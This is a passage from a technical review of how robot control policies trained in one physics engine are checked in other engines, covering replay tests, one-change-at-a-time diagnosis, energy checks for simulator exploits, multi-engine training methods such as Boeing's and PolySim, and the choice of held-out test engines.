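Isaac Gym's total accumulated error against the real arm, across all joints, was 114 radians, and Isaac Sim's was 152. Isaac Sim was closer to the real arm on four of the seven joints, but its errors on the last two made its total larger. Both simulators run on PhysX, so the difference probably came from the set-up. Albardaner and colleagues suspected that Isaac Sim was not enforcing the joints' speed limits. Moving joints together loads each one with the inertial forces of the others, which can push it to limits it never reaches alone.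 A replay should therefore include fast movements of the whole robot.

### Why open-loop agreement is weak evidence

A policy can behave very differently in two engines that match closely along a recording. The recording covers only the states that the robot visited. When the policy reacts to small errors, it reaches new states where the engines may disagree.

The ANYmal audit has a clear example, although it concerns learned simulators rather than conventional engines. The author trained a new simulator on 6 million time steps from the MuJoCo model and compared it with the one the original developers released. The table gives their prediction errors on MuJoCo recordings that neither was trained on, scaled by how much each quantity normally varies. One step is 20 milliseconds.

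| Learned simulator | 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Episodes in which the trusted policy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The new simulator was more accurate for the first two seconds, but the trusted walking policy fell in 39% of the episodes run in it. Comparing only short replays would have led to choosing the wrong simulator.

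Across 19 related simulators in the audit, prediction error at 100 steps had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with how well policies trained in them walked (interval −0.34 to 0.65). This gives little support to the claim in Google Research's *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a simulator which predicts further ahead leads to better policies, although the last prediction column fits that claim. Running the trusted policy in each simulator and measuring how well it followed commands gave a correlation of 0.79. That figure may be too high, since all 19 descended from one released simulator and the test may mostly measure how much each had changed from it.

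Open-loop disagreement can mislead just as easily. The audit's MuJoCo model had drifted so far after 100 steps of replay that assuming no motion at all would have been more accurate, and yet the trusted policy walked in it. A legged robot balances like an upside-down pendulum, whose tilt error θ grows roughly as

$$\theta(t) \approx \frac{\theta_0}{2}\, e^{t\sqrt{g/\ell}}.$$

When the height ℓ is half a metre, a difference of 0.01 degrees grows to about 35 degrees in two seconds. A policy corrects the error long before that, but recorded commands can't, so long replays are more informative for a robot arm on a fixed base than for a walking robot.

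### Changing one setting at a time

The AgiBot team made progress by changing the training simulation to resemble the MuJoCo one, one setting at a time, and watching for the same failure. Most engineers instead try to make the test engine behave more like the training engine. The table shows results for one policy over fifteen motions, with randomization and sensor noise off except in the first row.

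| Change made in Isaac Lab | Average share of each motion completed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Added joint friction | 100% |
| MuJoCo's motor controller | 100% |
| MuJoCo's foot shape, a cluster of small spheres | 49% |
| All three together | 63% |

Changing only the foot shape reproduced the failure without a change of engine, so the engines' contact equations weren't needed to explain it. The team had trained with a single mesh for each foot because that robot file had the more obvious name. Changing all three settings did less damage than changing the feet alone, so the motor settings partly hid the problem. An engineer who changes several things at once could easily miss a cause this way.

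Confirming one cause of a failure doesn't rule out others. Claude Opus and colleagues first blamed the robot's feet for nearly the whole gap between the engines, but withdrew that claim after finding that the heading was scrambled. Correcting the heading raised the average time before a fall from 2.4 to 5.5 seconds. After they retrained the policy with the right feet and corrected all three mistakes, the robot stayed up for the full 30 seconds.

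Settings that affect contact are the natural ones to vary when looking for an exploit. *Physical AI* lists the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and constraint softness as the settings that determine which numerical faults a policy can find. The time step can also change a score without changing how well the policy works. In *PhySA*, MuJoCo's usual step contained five substeps, which averaged out brief spikes at contact. With a coarser setting, the spikes dominated the measure of joint acceleration, though the policy acted just as often.

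A change that rescues the policy is not necessarily the cure. Zhou and colleagues replayed 21 failed episodes in which PhysX had thrown a can out of its basket, and changed one thing 0.1 seconds before the fault:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Can's median top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 m/s on how fast PhysX separates overlapping bodies | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
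| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

With more solver iterations, over half of the failed runs succeeded, but the can still shot away at 11 m/s. Almost any disturbance can change where a flying object lands, so the new successes don't show that the fault is fixed. The engineer has to check that the suspected fault itself, in this case the sudden speed, is gone.

They made the change late because making it from the first step also altered outcomes that the fault had not caused. Capping speed for whole episodes made one basket task harder, and success fell from 90% to 50%. As a control, they applied the brief cap to 133 episodes without the fault, and no outcome changed. The best evidence came from correcting the collision threshold that caused the false overlap. Success rose from 89 to 98 in 100 new episodes and stayed nearly the same on 39 other tasks, at 719 of 780 compared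 with 721.

Tuning can also cover up a fault. *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, a student report, moved a policy for the ANYmal-C from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo. The robot was unstable there until the students raised the joint stiffness from 40 to 100 and smoothed the commands with

$$a_t = 0.2\,\pi(s_t) + 0.8\,a_{t-1}.$$

At 50 commands a second, this filter delays slow movements by about 80 milliseconds. The robot then walked, but its joint angles differed between the simulators by 0.07 to 0.40 radians, depending on the joint. The students attribute much of this difference to contact. The stiffer joints and the delay could also account for some of it. Running the same gains and filter in Isaac Lab would have shown how much.

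### Forces, penetration and energy

Once the engineer knows the step at which the motions diverge, each engine's contact records for it can help identify the cause. If an overlap appears within one step although the bodies barely moved, the likely cause is collision detection. If the overlap grows gradually under load, the contact is probably too soft. A sideways force greater than μ times the normal force means that the friction limit isn't circular.

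A difference in forces between the two engines is, on its own, weak evidence of what caused a failure. In the ANYmal-C test, the right front foot's regular force peaks reached about 400 N in Isaac Lab and 275 N in MuJoCo, but the timing of the steps agreed and the robot walked in both.

Energy is a better guide to exploits. Over one complete contact, from touching to letting go, the robot and the objects around it can gain no more energy than the motors and any other outside forces put in:

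$$\Delta E \le \sum_k h\,\tau_k \cdot \dot q_k + W_{\text{other}}.$$

Here E includes gravitational potential and kinetic energy, and the sum adds the motors' work over all time steps. The check should cover the whole contact, because a soft floor legitimately stores energy and returns it. Any clear excess is energy the engine created. Zhou and colleagues' 10-gram can sped up from 0.2 to 22 m/s, a gain of 2.4 J, while no part of the robot touched it.

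Their tool automatically flags such events by looking for objects that speed up after a contact by more than gravity or a moving robot could explain. Five robotics engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can task. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the checked flags were correct, so a person still needs to watch the flagged episodes.

### Fragility or an exploit

To test whether the policy is fragile, the engineer varies friction, masses, motor strength and delays in the training engine by amounts the real robot might encounter. A policy that fails when friction changes by 10% would probably also fail in any second engine and on the robot.

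Varying the parameters doesn't always distinguish an exploit from a fragile policy. Pushing a ramp through a wall at one exact angle is an exploit, but small changes would break it too. The fluttering robotic fish keeps its advantage when the fluid coefficients vary, which makes simple fragility less likely. The engineer then needs to find the specific physics the policy depends on.

A moderate drop may need no special explanation at all. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a bias that appears whenever someone optimises in an imperfect simulator:

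$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J(\theta)\Big] \ge \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big].$$

Suppose ten policies all have a true score of 100, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The policy with the highest simulated score will score about 108 on average, but only about 100 in a second engine with unrelated errors. The first simulator's errors inflated the policy's score, but there is no single exploit to find.

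Testing checkpoints from different stages of training in both engines can help find the cause. If the score keeps rising in the training engine while it falls in the test engine, the policy is specialising in something that only the training engine has. This may not be an exploit. The AgiBot policy looked acceptable in MuJoCo after about 2,000 training iterations and got worse as training continued, but the team traced its failures to the wrong foot shape and two mistakes in the inputs.

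### The 270 g quadruped

In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) followed much of this procedure with MiNI-Q, a 270-gram quadruped. Its eight joints can turn all the way round, so it can walk on either side of its body. Its lower legs weigh about 1 gram each.

They began with the motors. They mounted a single leg on a test stand and fitted stiffness, damping, armature and friction in MuJoCo until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. This cut the typical angle error from 0.49 radians to 0.03 or less. They then used the same values in MuJoCo, Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab.

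The parity check fed the same recorded joint and body states through each simulator's observation code. The resulting lists of 86 numbers agreed to single precision, about seven significant digits. That ruled out mistakes in order, scaling and angle conventions. Angle conventions were a real risk on this robot because the reading for a joint that turns past 180 degrees can suddenly jump to −180.

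They also replayed one recorded episode in all three simulators, and ran the policy with feedback. Torque control failed badly, but only in Isaac Gym:

| Simulator | Motor commands | Time step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | torque | 2 ms | failed |
| Isaac Gym | target angle | 2 ms | worked |
| MuJoCo | torque | 1 ms | worked |
| Isaac Lab | target angle | 2 ms | worked |

Flores Alvarez and colleagues explain that Isaac Gym holds a commanded torque constant for the whole 2 ms step while its solver iterates several times. On the robot's light legs, this constant torque interacted badly with the contact forces. MuJoCo computed each 1 ms step in one piece. When the policy commands target angles instead of torques, PhysX, Isaac Gym's physics engine, can include the motor's spring and damper in its own calculation, so the torque changes as the joint moves.

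The two Isaac Gym rows support blaming torque control, because the engine and step were the same in both. The role of the 2 ms step is less certain, because the torque runs in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo differed in both engine and step. The study reports no torque run in Isaac Gym at 1 ms or in MuJoCo at 2 ms, either of which would have helped separate the effect of the step from that of the engine.

The fitted values make it plausible that contact was involved. The simulated motor could deliver at most 0.228 N·m, and each joint had an armature of 0.000657 kg·m². In free air, full torque for 2 ms changes the joint's speed by only

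$$\frac{0.228 \times 0.002}{0.000657} \approx 0.7\ \text{rad/s}.$$

Without armature, a 5 cm rod weighing 1 gram would gain about 550 rad/s in the same step. The armature should therefore have kept a freely swinging leg stable, if Isaac Gym applied it correctly.

The team switched training to target angles, which it also used in Isaac Lab and on the robot, but kept torque control for the MuJoCo test. At a commanded 0.15 m/s, the real robot's speed error was 0.037 m/s upright and 0.050 m/s upside down. The team also dropped or threw the robot in 30 trials, and it resumed walking in 24. The failures included motors shutting off, a loose battery contact and a slipped belt.

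The fault here was in how the team had set up the training engine. If they had looked only at a policy trained with torque control and seen it fail in MuJoCo, they could easily have blamed the policy or the test engine. Retraining the policy with more randomization would not have fixed the fault.

### Has anyone isolated an exploit this way?

No published study appears to have taken a policy trained in a conventional physics engine, ruled out translation mistakes and fragility, and then traced its failure in a second engine to an exploit. Zhou and colleagues isolated an engine error thoroughly, but the error mostly hurt their policies' performance. In 19 successful episodes, the engine also threw or jolted an object, and 10 of these episodes failed when the team replayed them with the speed cap. Some of those successes may have been luck, such as a can landing back in the basket, but nothing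 suggests that the policy had learned to cause the throws or jolts.

The ANYmal audit comes closer to finding the cause. The policies that fell in every MuJoCo episode had returns of 3.8 to 5.1 in the simulators they were trained in, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released simulator. Their simulated states and commands were about seven times further from the simulators' training data than the trusted policy's. The audit calls this model exploitation, and the evidence is good. However, the simulators were neural networks trained on data that contained no falls, which is a different weakness from a wrong friction law or collision test.

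The student report on the ANYmal-C suggests that a policy could exploit slight gaps at the joints in PhysX, but doesn't test this. The exploit is also unlikely in Isaac Lab, which simulates such robots in generalised coordinates, so their joints can't separate.

A convincing test would remove the suspected error from the training engine and change nothing else. For the robot that sets off diagonally because a box-shaped friction limit gives it extra grip, an engineer could switch on cone friction in PyBullet and run the unchanged policy again. If the robot now slips when it starts diagonally, as it does in the second engine, the friction limit is the likely cause. Retraining with cone friction should then produce a robot that no longer prefers diagonals. If the second engine allows a box-shaped limit, adding it there should restore the extra grip on diagonals.

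Such a study could be done entirely in simulation. It may not exist because exploits of this kind are rare in well-configured training, or because teams retrain a failed policy without finding out why it failed. The published evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What to do about each cause

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Translation mistake | Correct the interface and test the same policy again, without retraining |
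| Wrong robot model | Correct it from measurements of the robot, and retrain if the training model was wrong |
| Faulty set-up of the training engine | Change the time step, solver or motor interface, then retrain |
| Error in the test engine | Repair it or use another engine, and discard the affected results |
| Fragile policy | Widen the randomization of the parameters that broke it, then retrain |
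| Exploit | Remove the physics error from the training engine, then retrain |

A mismatch in joint order can be fixed with something as small as Isaac Lab's reordering file. Retraining the policy in response to a translation mistake wastes computing time and may teach it to work with the scrambled inputs.

An exploit is harder to remove when the engine has no setting for the faulty physics. The team can then limit what the policy may do, as the robotic fish's designers did by capping its tail frequency, or add a penalty for the behaviour. A penalty is riskier, because training may produce a slightly different motion that uses the same error. Retraining from scratch is usually safer than starting from the old network, which may retain parts of the exploit.

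## Training or selecting policies in several engines at once

An exploit raises a policy's score only in engines that have the error it relies on. Scoring each policy in several engines during training therefore discourages exploits, because a trick that works in only one engine raises the overall score less. But those engines can then no longer serve as an independent test.

### Boeing's method

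Boeing's doctoral thesis, *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009), set out this approach. It built on earlier work by Jakobi, in which a simulation's designer decided which features a controller could safely rely on. The simulation varied everything else at random from trial to trial so that no controller could come to depend on it. Jakobi's method required an experienced designer and a new simulator for every task.

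Boeing replaces the designer's judgement with a comparison between engines. He treats features on which the engines agree as trustworthy, and uses the differences between them in place of Jakobi's random variation. His example is when a walking robot's foot strikes the floor. In a single engine the foot always lands at the same time, so a controller can come to depend on that timing. Another engine may have a different integrator or collision detector and put the landing slightly earlier or later, so a controller that has to walk in both must tolerate the difference.

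The method assumes that each engine matches the real world more often than not. That isn't quite enough, because the engines also have to be wrong for different reasons. Suppose three engines each predict correctly with probability p whether a foot will slip. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right with probability

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3},$$

which is 93% for p = 0.7. If all three rely on the same simplification, they are right or wrong together, and their agreement is worth no more than one engine's prediction, 70%.

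Boeing wrote software that runs one robot model and one control program in any of 13 engines. He searched for controllers with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, gives each a score called its fitness, and creates new candidates by recombining and mutating the best. Each candidate was a gait for Andy 2, a 35 cm humanoid with five motors in each leg. The fitness depended on distance, speed, posture and the position of the feet. In each generation, the program did the following:

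1. It ran each gait in one engine after another.
2. If the robot fell in any engine, the gait got a total score of zero and skipped the remaining engines.
3. Otherwise, the program normalised the gait's fitness in each engine, using the mean and standard deviation of the previous generation's scores there.
4. It added up the normalised scores and passed the total to the genetic algorithm.

For a gait that stays upright everywhere, the total is

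$$F = \sum_i \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $f_i$ is its fitness in engine i, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation. Normalising matters because Novodex, the engine that later became PhysX, gave consistently higher raw scores than ODE and would have dominated a plain sum. Anyone who copies the recipe should make sure that a fall still gets the lowest total, since a normalised score can be negative.

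Boeing wanted to prevent exploits such as a gait that drives a foot deep into the floor, so that the engine's correction of the overlap throws the robot forwards or upwards. The same motion is unlikely to produce a helpful push in every engine.

### Results on the walking robot

Boeing evolved eight gaits in single engines and eight in several engines at once, then tested all sixteen on the real robot. Only two of the single-engine gaits worked at all. One sometimes took half a step before falling, which Boeing attributed to luck. The other was evolved in ODE, but a second gait evolved in ODE failed.

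All eight multi-engine gaits walked, six of them about as well as a hand-designed gait. One was worse than the best single-engine gait. The sample is small, but a split as uneven as two against eight would occur less than 1% of the time if both methods were equally good.

The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from using different engines or just from more variation. A fair comparison would evolve a gait in one engine with randomly varied friction, masses and delays, using the same amount of computing. Boeing lists a direct comparison with Jakobi's method as future work.

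One of the single-engine gaits provides an early example of successful cross-engine validation. The robot walked steadily in the engine where the gait had evolved, but fell in a second engine and on the hardware. The second engine predicted the failure but not the way the robot would fall. In that engine, the robot rocked from side to side on the spot and fell after about five seconds, while the real robot attempted a step and fell.

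Testing in two engines took 1.8 times as long as in one, and testing in five took about 4.5 times as long. The time grew slightly more slowly than the number of engines because a gait that falls in one engine doesn't need to run in the others. Boeing and Bräunl (2012) later presented the approach at a robotics conference in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*.

### Results under water

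Boeing repeated the experiment with Mako, a 1.34 m underwater vehicle that had to follow a pool wall at a distance of one metre. One of his two water models applies drag and lift directly to the hull, and the other represents the water as interacting particles.

Three controllers, each evolved with only one of these models, failed to follow the wall in the pool. A controller evolved with both models followed it in five trials, despite some false sonar readings in one trial. Boeing also reports that controllers evolved with one water model worked in other engines that used the same model but failed in the pool. He concludes that fundamental differences between simulations matter more than differences in how two programs implement the same model. His conclusion rests on very few controllers, but it fits the argument about independent errors.

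### A second engine as a filter

A team can also keep the second engine out of training and use it only to choose which behaviours to try on the robot. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, did this with kicks for the Nao, a 58 cm humanoid. A genetic algorithm evolved the kicks in the simulator V-REP, running on Bullet, and he then replayed them in Webots, a simulator based on ODE. To check the method, he took ten kicks that worked well in V-REP and tried them all on the robot, whatever had happened in Webots:

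| Result in Webots | Kicks | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable, 1 not |
| Sometimes unstable | 3 | 2 falls, 1 effective but shaky kick |
| Always unstable | 2 | 2 falls |

If Eaton had sent only the five stable kicks to the robot, he would have kept every fully stable one and cut the unsatisfactory trials from six to one. That is a good result for a check that takes little work. But the ten kicks came from a single evolutionary run, so they may have been closely related. He also ran them more slowly on the robot than in simulation, which made them more likely to work. V-REP's Nao model had known errors in its centres of mass, so some of the failures may have come from the model rather than the engine.

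### PolySim

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning by training one policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. Each simulator runs as a separate process, and a program between the simulators and the learning algorithm converts units, reference frames and commands. It also matches friction, motor gains and time steps as closely as the simulators allow. The learning algorithm updates the policy from all the simulators' episodes together.

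They trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate 14 recorded motions and tested the policies in MuJoCo, which had played no part in training. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives success rates for some of the combinations:

| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
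| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.500 |
| Isaac Sim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 0.121 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| All three | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.564 |

Lei and colleagues' headline result is a 52.8% improvement in MuJoCo. This figure is the difference in percentage points between using all three simulators and using Isaac Sim alone, the weakest choice. The gain over Isaac Gym alone is 6.4 points.

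That smaller gain could easily come from a single motion. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/140, which would fit ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. If the team tested this way, the three-simulator policies succeeded in 79 attempts and the Isaac Gym policies in 70, a difference of nine, which is fewer than the ten attempts made at each motion.

Adding a simulator doesn't always help. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together did slightly worse in MuJoCo than policies trained in Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, however, the policies trained in both scored 0.400, while those trained in only one of the two scored 0.143 and 0.043. Among policies trained in a single simulator, only those from Isaac Gym transferred well to MuJoCo, so Isaac Gym may account for much of the three-simulator result there.

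The most surprising result is the poor transfer between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which both run on PhysX. Only 32% of attempts succeeded in one direction and 14% in the other. Policies from Genesis did much better in Isaac Sim than policies from Isaac Gym did. Differences between contact models can hardly explain this. More likely causes are different defaults, such as the damping and speed limits that NVIDIA lists, or remaining conversion mistakes. PolySim's policies therefore probably learned, in part, to cope with differences in set-up. For catching errors in contact physics, the three simulators amount to only two engines.

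Adding a second engine to training can also improve a policy's performance in the first. Adding Genesis to Isaac Gym kept the success rate in Isaac Gym at 1.000 and cut the position error there from 140 to 109 mm. With all three simulators, the error was 116 mm and the success rate fell to 0.929.

### Training in one engine after another

A simpler way to use several engines is to train a policy in one, then continue training it in the next. Lei and colleagues tried this on five motions, with two and three simulators in different orders, and tested the policies in simulators not used in training. Compared with training in a single simulator, success rose by only 3.5% in Isaac Sim and 4.9% in Genesis, and fell in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo.

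A third stage could make policies worse in simulators they had already trained in. Success was 10.7% lower in Isaac Gym and 0.6% lower in Genesis after three stages than after two. Lei and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it adapts to new data. Training in parallel avoids the problem because every update includes episodes from every simulator.

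### Time, randomization and hardware

In each training iteration, PolySim has to wait for its slowest simulator. An iteration takes 2.1 seconds in Isaac Gym alone, 4.7 in Genesis alone, and 5.0 with all three simulators. Lei and colleagues call the overhead negligible because it adds only 0.3 seconds to the time for Genesis alone. But a team that now trains in Isaac Gym would wait 2.4 times as long. The hardest motions were trained for 20,000 iterations, which would take about 28 hours instead of 12. In 28 hours, the team could instead run more than twice as many iterations in Isaac Gym alone, or cover a wider range of randomized parameters.

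The comparison with ordinary domain randomization covers only one motion, "Kobe". In MuJoCo, policies trained with randomization in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded 10% of the time. Training in both simulators together also gave 10%, and adding Genesis raised this to 100%. Genesis is the only one of the three that doesn't run on PhysX, which suggests that adding a different engine can help in a way that combining two versions of the same engine doesn't. But Kobe is not a typical motion, since the three-simulator policy succeeds on it every time but averages 56% over 14 motions.

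The team also ran PolySim policies trained with several simulators and domain randomization on a real G1, and reports that all of them worked without further training. It gives no success rates, tracking errors, or comparison with a policy trained in one simulator for these trials. The trials show that such policies can work on hardware, but not that they work because of the extra simulators.

### The theorem

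Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any one of them. They describe an engine by its transition probabilities $T_i(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which say where the robot is likely to be after one step if it takes action a in state s. The same probabilities for the real world are $T_0$. An engine's distance from reality is

$$\Delta_i = \sup_{s,a} W_1\big(T_0(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T_i(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

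$W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the minimum average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The supremum gives the value at the state and action where the engine is most wrong.

The sim-to-real gap $G_i$ is the largest difference, over all policies considered, between the return in the engine and the return in reality. It has an upper bound:

$$G_i \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L_V\, \Delta_i.$$

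Here γ is the discount factor, and $L_V$ limits how sharply the expected return can change between neighbouring states. The same bound holds for a mixture $T_Q = \sum_i w_i T_i$, whose weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If a mixture is closer to reality than any single engine, its bound is lower.

Lei and colleagues assume that such a mixture exists, and it may not. Suppose three engines differ only in friction, with coefficients of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the real floor has 0.5:

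| | Friction coefficient | Distance from the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| Real floor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Engine A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Engine B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Engine C | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Equal mixture, on average | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Every mixture of the three engines has an average friction coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8, so none comes closer to the real floor's friction than engine A alone. An equal mixture is twice as far from it as engine A is. Under a load of 100 N, a foot that pushes sideways with 55 N holds in all three engines but slips on the real floor. Randomizing the friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.9 in any one of the engines would have prepared the policy for this.

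A real coefficient between those of the engines doesn't automatically rescue the argument. Suppose it is 0.65. A mixture of engines A and B gives 0.6 half the time and 0.7 the other half, but never 0.65. If an engine is deterministic, it predicts a single next state $x_i$. With a real next state $x_0$, the theorem's distance for that state and action is

$$W_1 = \sum_i w_i\, d(x_i, x_0),$$

where d is the distance between two states. This is the average of the engines' individual errors, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them.

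A mixture of deterministic engines can only have a smaller worst error than its best single engine if the engines are wrong in different situations. If one engine is off by 10 mm when a foot slides and exact when it lands, and the reverse is true of another, each has a worst error of 10 mm, but an equal mixture has an error of 5 mm in both situations. The theorem therefore supports combining engines with different weaknesses, but not simply adding more engines.

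Even then, the proof compares upper bounds on the gap. An engine with a bound of 20 points may have an actual gap of 5, while a mixture with a bound of 15 has a gap of 12. To get around this, the proof asserts that for the best engine, some policy's gap comes arbitrarily close to the bound. That would require the robot to spend practically all its time in the states where the engine is most wrong, which doesn't generally happen. The proof also uses the best possible weights, which nobody can know without measurements from the real robot.

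### What training in several engines rewards

The theorem assumes that an engine is drawn at random at every time step, whereas PolySim keeps each training episode in one engine. Suppose a foot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.7 to avoid slipping, and the two engines use 0.6 and 0.8. Switching engines at every step makes the foot alternate between gripping and slipping within milliseconds, while keeping one engine per episode makes it slip throughout some episodes and never in others. A policy that copes with one of these conditions may not cope with the other.

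For whole episodes, the average return is easy to write down. With $e_i(\pi)$ as engine i's error for policy π, as before,

$$\sum_i w_i R_i(\pi) = R_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \sum_i w_i e_i(\pi).$$

Averaging across engines cancels errors in opposite directions, which is the main benefit of the method. But an exploit that gains 30 points in one of three equally weighted engines still adds 10 points to the average. Training will keep it unless it loses more than 30 points in total across the other two. A policy that receives its recent observations might also identify the engine, for instance from how the joints respond, and use the exploit only there.

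Boeing's zero for a fall in any engine is stricter, and he also mentions the median as a way to limit the influence of one unusual engine. The made-up scores below show how the choice of rule can change which gait wins:

| Gait | Scores in three engines | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits an error in one engine | 100, 40, 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Sound | 55, 55, 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
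| Sound, but one engine has a fault | 55, 55, 0 | 37 | 55 | 0 |

Ranking policies by their mean score puts the exploit above the sound gait. Using the lowest score instead rules out the exploit, but it also rules out a sound gait when one engine has a fault like the one that threw cans out of their baskets in PhysX 5.3.1. The median ranks the gaits correctly in both cases, as long as two of the three engines are right.

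A genetic algorithm can use any of these rules because it needs only one score per candidate. Standard reinforcement learning maximises an average, so PolySim's approach is the easiest to implement there. Rewarding the median would require running the same policy from the same starting state in every engine and comparing the episodes before each update.

### Contact behaviour between the engines

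Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *PaletteSim* that each PolySim episode still follows one engine's contact model, so the policy never experiences intermediate contact behaviour. They trained a neural network on 251,000 simulated trajectories from MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. The network computes how contact changes the robot's motion, and two additional input numbers control which engine it resembles. Each engine corresponds to one quadrant of the plane these numbers span, and moving between quadrants changes the contact behaviour gradually.

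To test whether such intermediate behaviour is realistic, they fitted the two numbers and the physical parameters to recordings of a real G1 and of tossed boxes, then predicted recordings left out of the fit. Prediction loss was 20.4% lower for walking and 8.1% lower for the boxes than with the best of four fixed settings, one for each engine. This is some evidence that real contact can lie between the engines, at least as the network represents them. Part of the gain may come from having two more numbers to adjust, since each fixed setting was only one point in its engine's quadrant.

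They also trained a walking policy with the two numbers drawn at random for each episode. On the real robot, it strayed 25.9% less from the commanded paths than a policy trained in MuJoCo Warp with the same rewards and the same randomization of physical parameters. This is closer than PolySim's trials to a fair hardware comparison between training in several engines and ordinary randomization in one. However, the first policy was trained in a neural simulator and the second in a conventional one. Training another policy in the neural simulator, with the two numbers fixed at MuJoCo's setting, would separate the effect of the simulator type from the effect of varying the engine.

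### Why one engine has to be held out

A high score in a training engine is weak evidence that a policy will work elsewhere. PolySim's policies trained in three simulators succeeded in 100% of attempts in Isaac Sim and 93% in Isaac Gym, both of which were training engines, but only 56% in MuJoCo, which was not.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score in an engine has a similar effect. Suppose a bad checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing in the test engine because that engine's errors happen to favour it. If a team tests 20 bad checkpoints and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

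$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the true figure will usually be lower. Running more episodes won't solve the problem, because the engine makes the same errors in every episode. The chosen checkpoint needs to be tested in another engine.

An engine also stops being an independent test if researchers redesign the training after a policy fails in it. Correcting a joint order after a parity check doesn't have this effect, because the check doesn't use the policy's score.

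A team with enough engines can split them into training, validation and test sets, as machine-learning researchers split data. For example, it might train in PhysX and Genesis, use MuJoCo to choose checkpoints and adjust rewards, and run the final policy once in Drake. If the policy fails in Drake and the team changes it in response, Drake becomes part of development, and the next final test needs another engine or the robot.

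The held-out engine also has to compute physics differently from the training engine. Isaac Sim is a poor choice for testing a policy trained in Isaac Gym because both use PhysX. Newton's MuJoCo solver is likewise a poor choice after training in MuJoCo. For a policy trained in PaletteSim, none of the four engines that supplied PaletteSim's data is fully independent, even though the policy never ran in them.

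Testing in a single held-out engine gives only a rough idea of how a policy will do elsewhere. In PolySim's experiments, policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 40% of attempts in Isaac Gym, while those trained in Isaac Gym and Genesis succeeded in 83% in Isaac Sim. Holding out each engine in turn shows how much the result depends on which engine is held out, but it tests the training method rather than a particular policy, because each rotation produces a different policy.

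A team with only two engines must choose between using the second to add variety to training and keeping it for an independent test. The published results favour the independent test. Adding two simulators to Isaac Gym in PolySim's training improved results in MuJoCo by only 6.4 points, while testing in Eaton's second simulator, which was not used in training, identified all four kicks that were stable on the robot. A team can still add variety by randomizing friction, masses and delays in the training engine.

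## When the engines agree and the real robot does not

A policy can pass in every test engine and still fail on the robot if it relies on a simplification that all the engines make.

### What nearly every engine leaves out

Rigid-body engines compute contact forces in different ways, but they start from much the same picture of a robot. Most of them make these simplifications by default:

| Shared approximation | What real robots do | A policy that could pass in every engine and then fail |
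|---|---|---|
| Links never bend | Long legs and arms flex under load | Places a fingertip to the millimetre while holding something heavy |
| Bodies touch at points | A foot presses on an area and resists twisting | Turns by spinning on one heel |
| Friction follows Coulomb's law with a fixed coefficient | Grip changes with speed, dust, moisture and wear | Runs just below the slipping limit |
| Motors deliver the commanded torque at once | Motors respond late and weaken as they heat up | Jumps repeatedly at full torque |
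| Gears have no play (backlash) | A joint can move slightly before the gear teeth meet | Balances by reversing a joint rapidly |
| The robot file is correct | Cables, screws and batteries shift the mass | Relies on an exact centre of mass |

Some of these effects are large. With one degree of play in the hip gears, the foot of a 60 cm leg can move by a centimetre while the motor stands still. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per °C, so a motor that has warmed up by 60 °C has about 24% more resistance. If the battery voltage sets the limit, the motor's maximum torque at standstill is about 19% lower. A simulation with a fixed torque limit leaves out this loss in any engine, so the simulated robot's jumps don't weaken as they would when real motors heat up.

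Engineers can add some of these effects by hand, such as a delay or a torque limit that falls with speed.

The robot file is especially easy to share between engines without noticing. According to NVIDIA, Isaac Lab's current tasks use the same USD files with PhysX and Newton. If the file gives a 30 kg robot a mass of 27 kg, both engines simulate a 27 kg robot.

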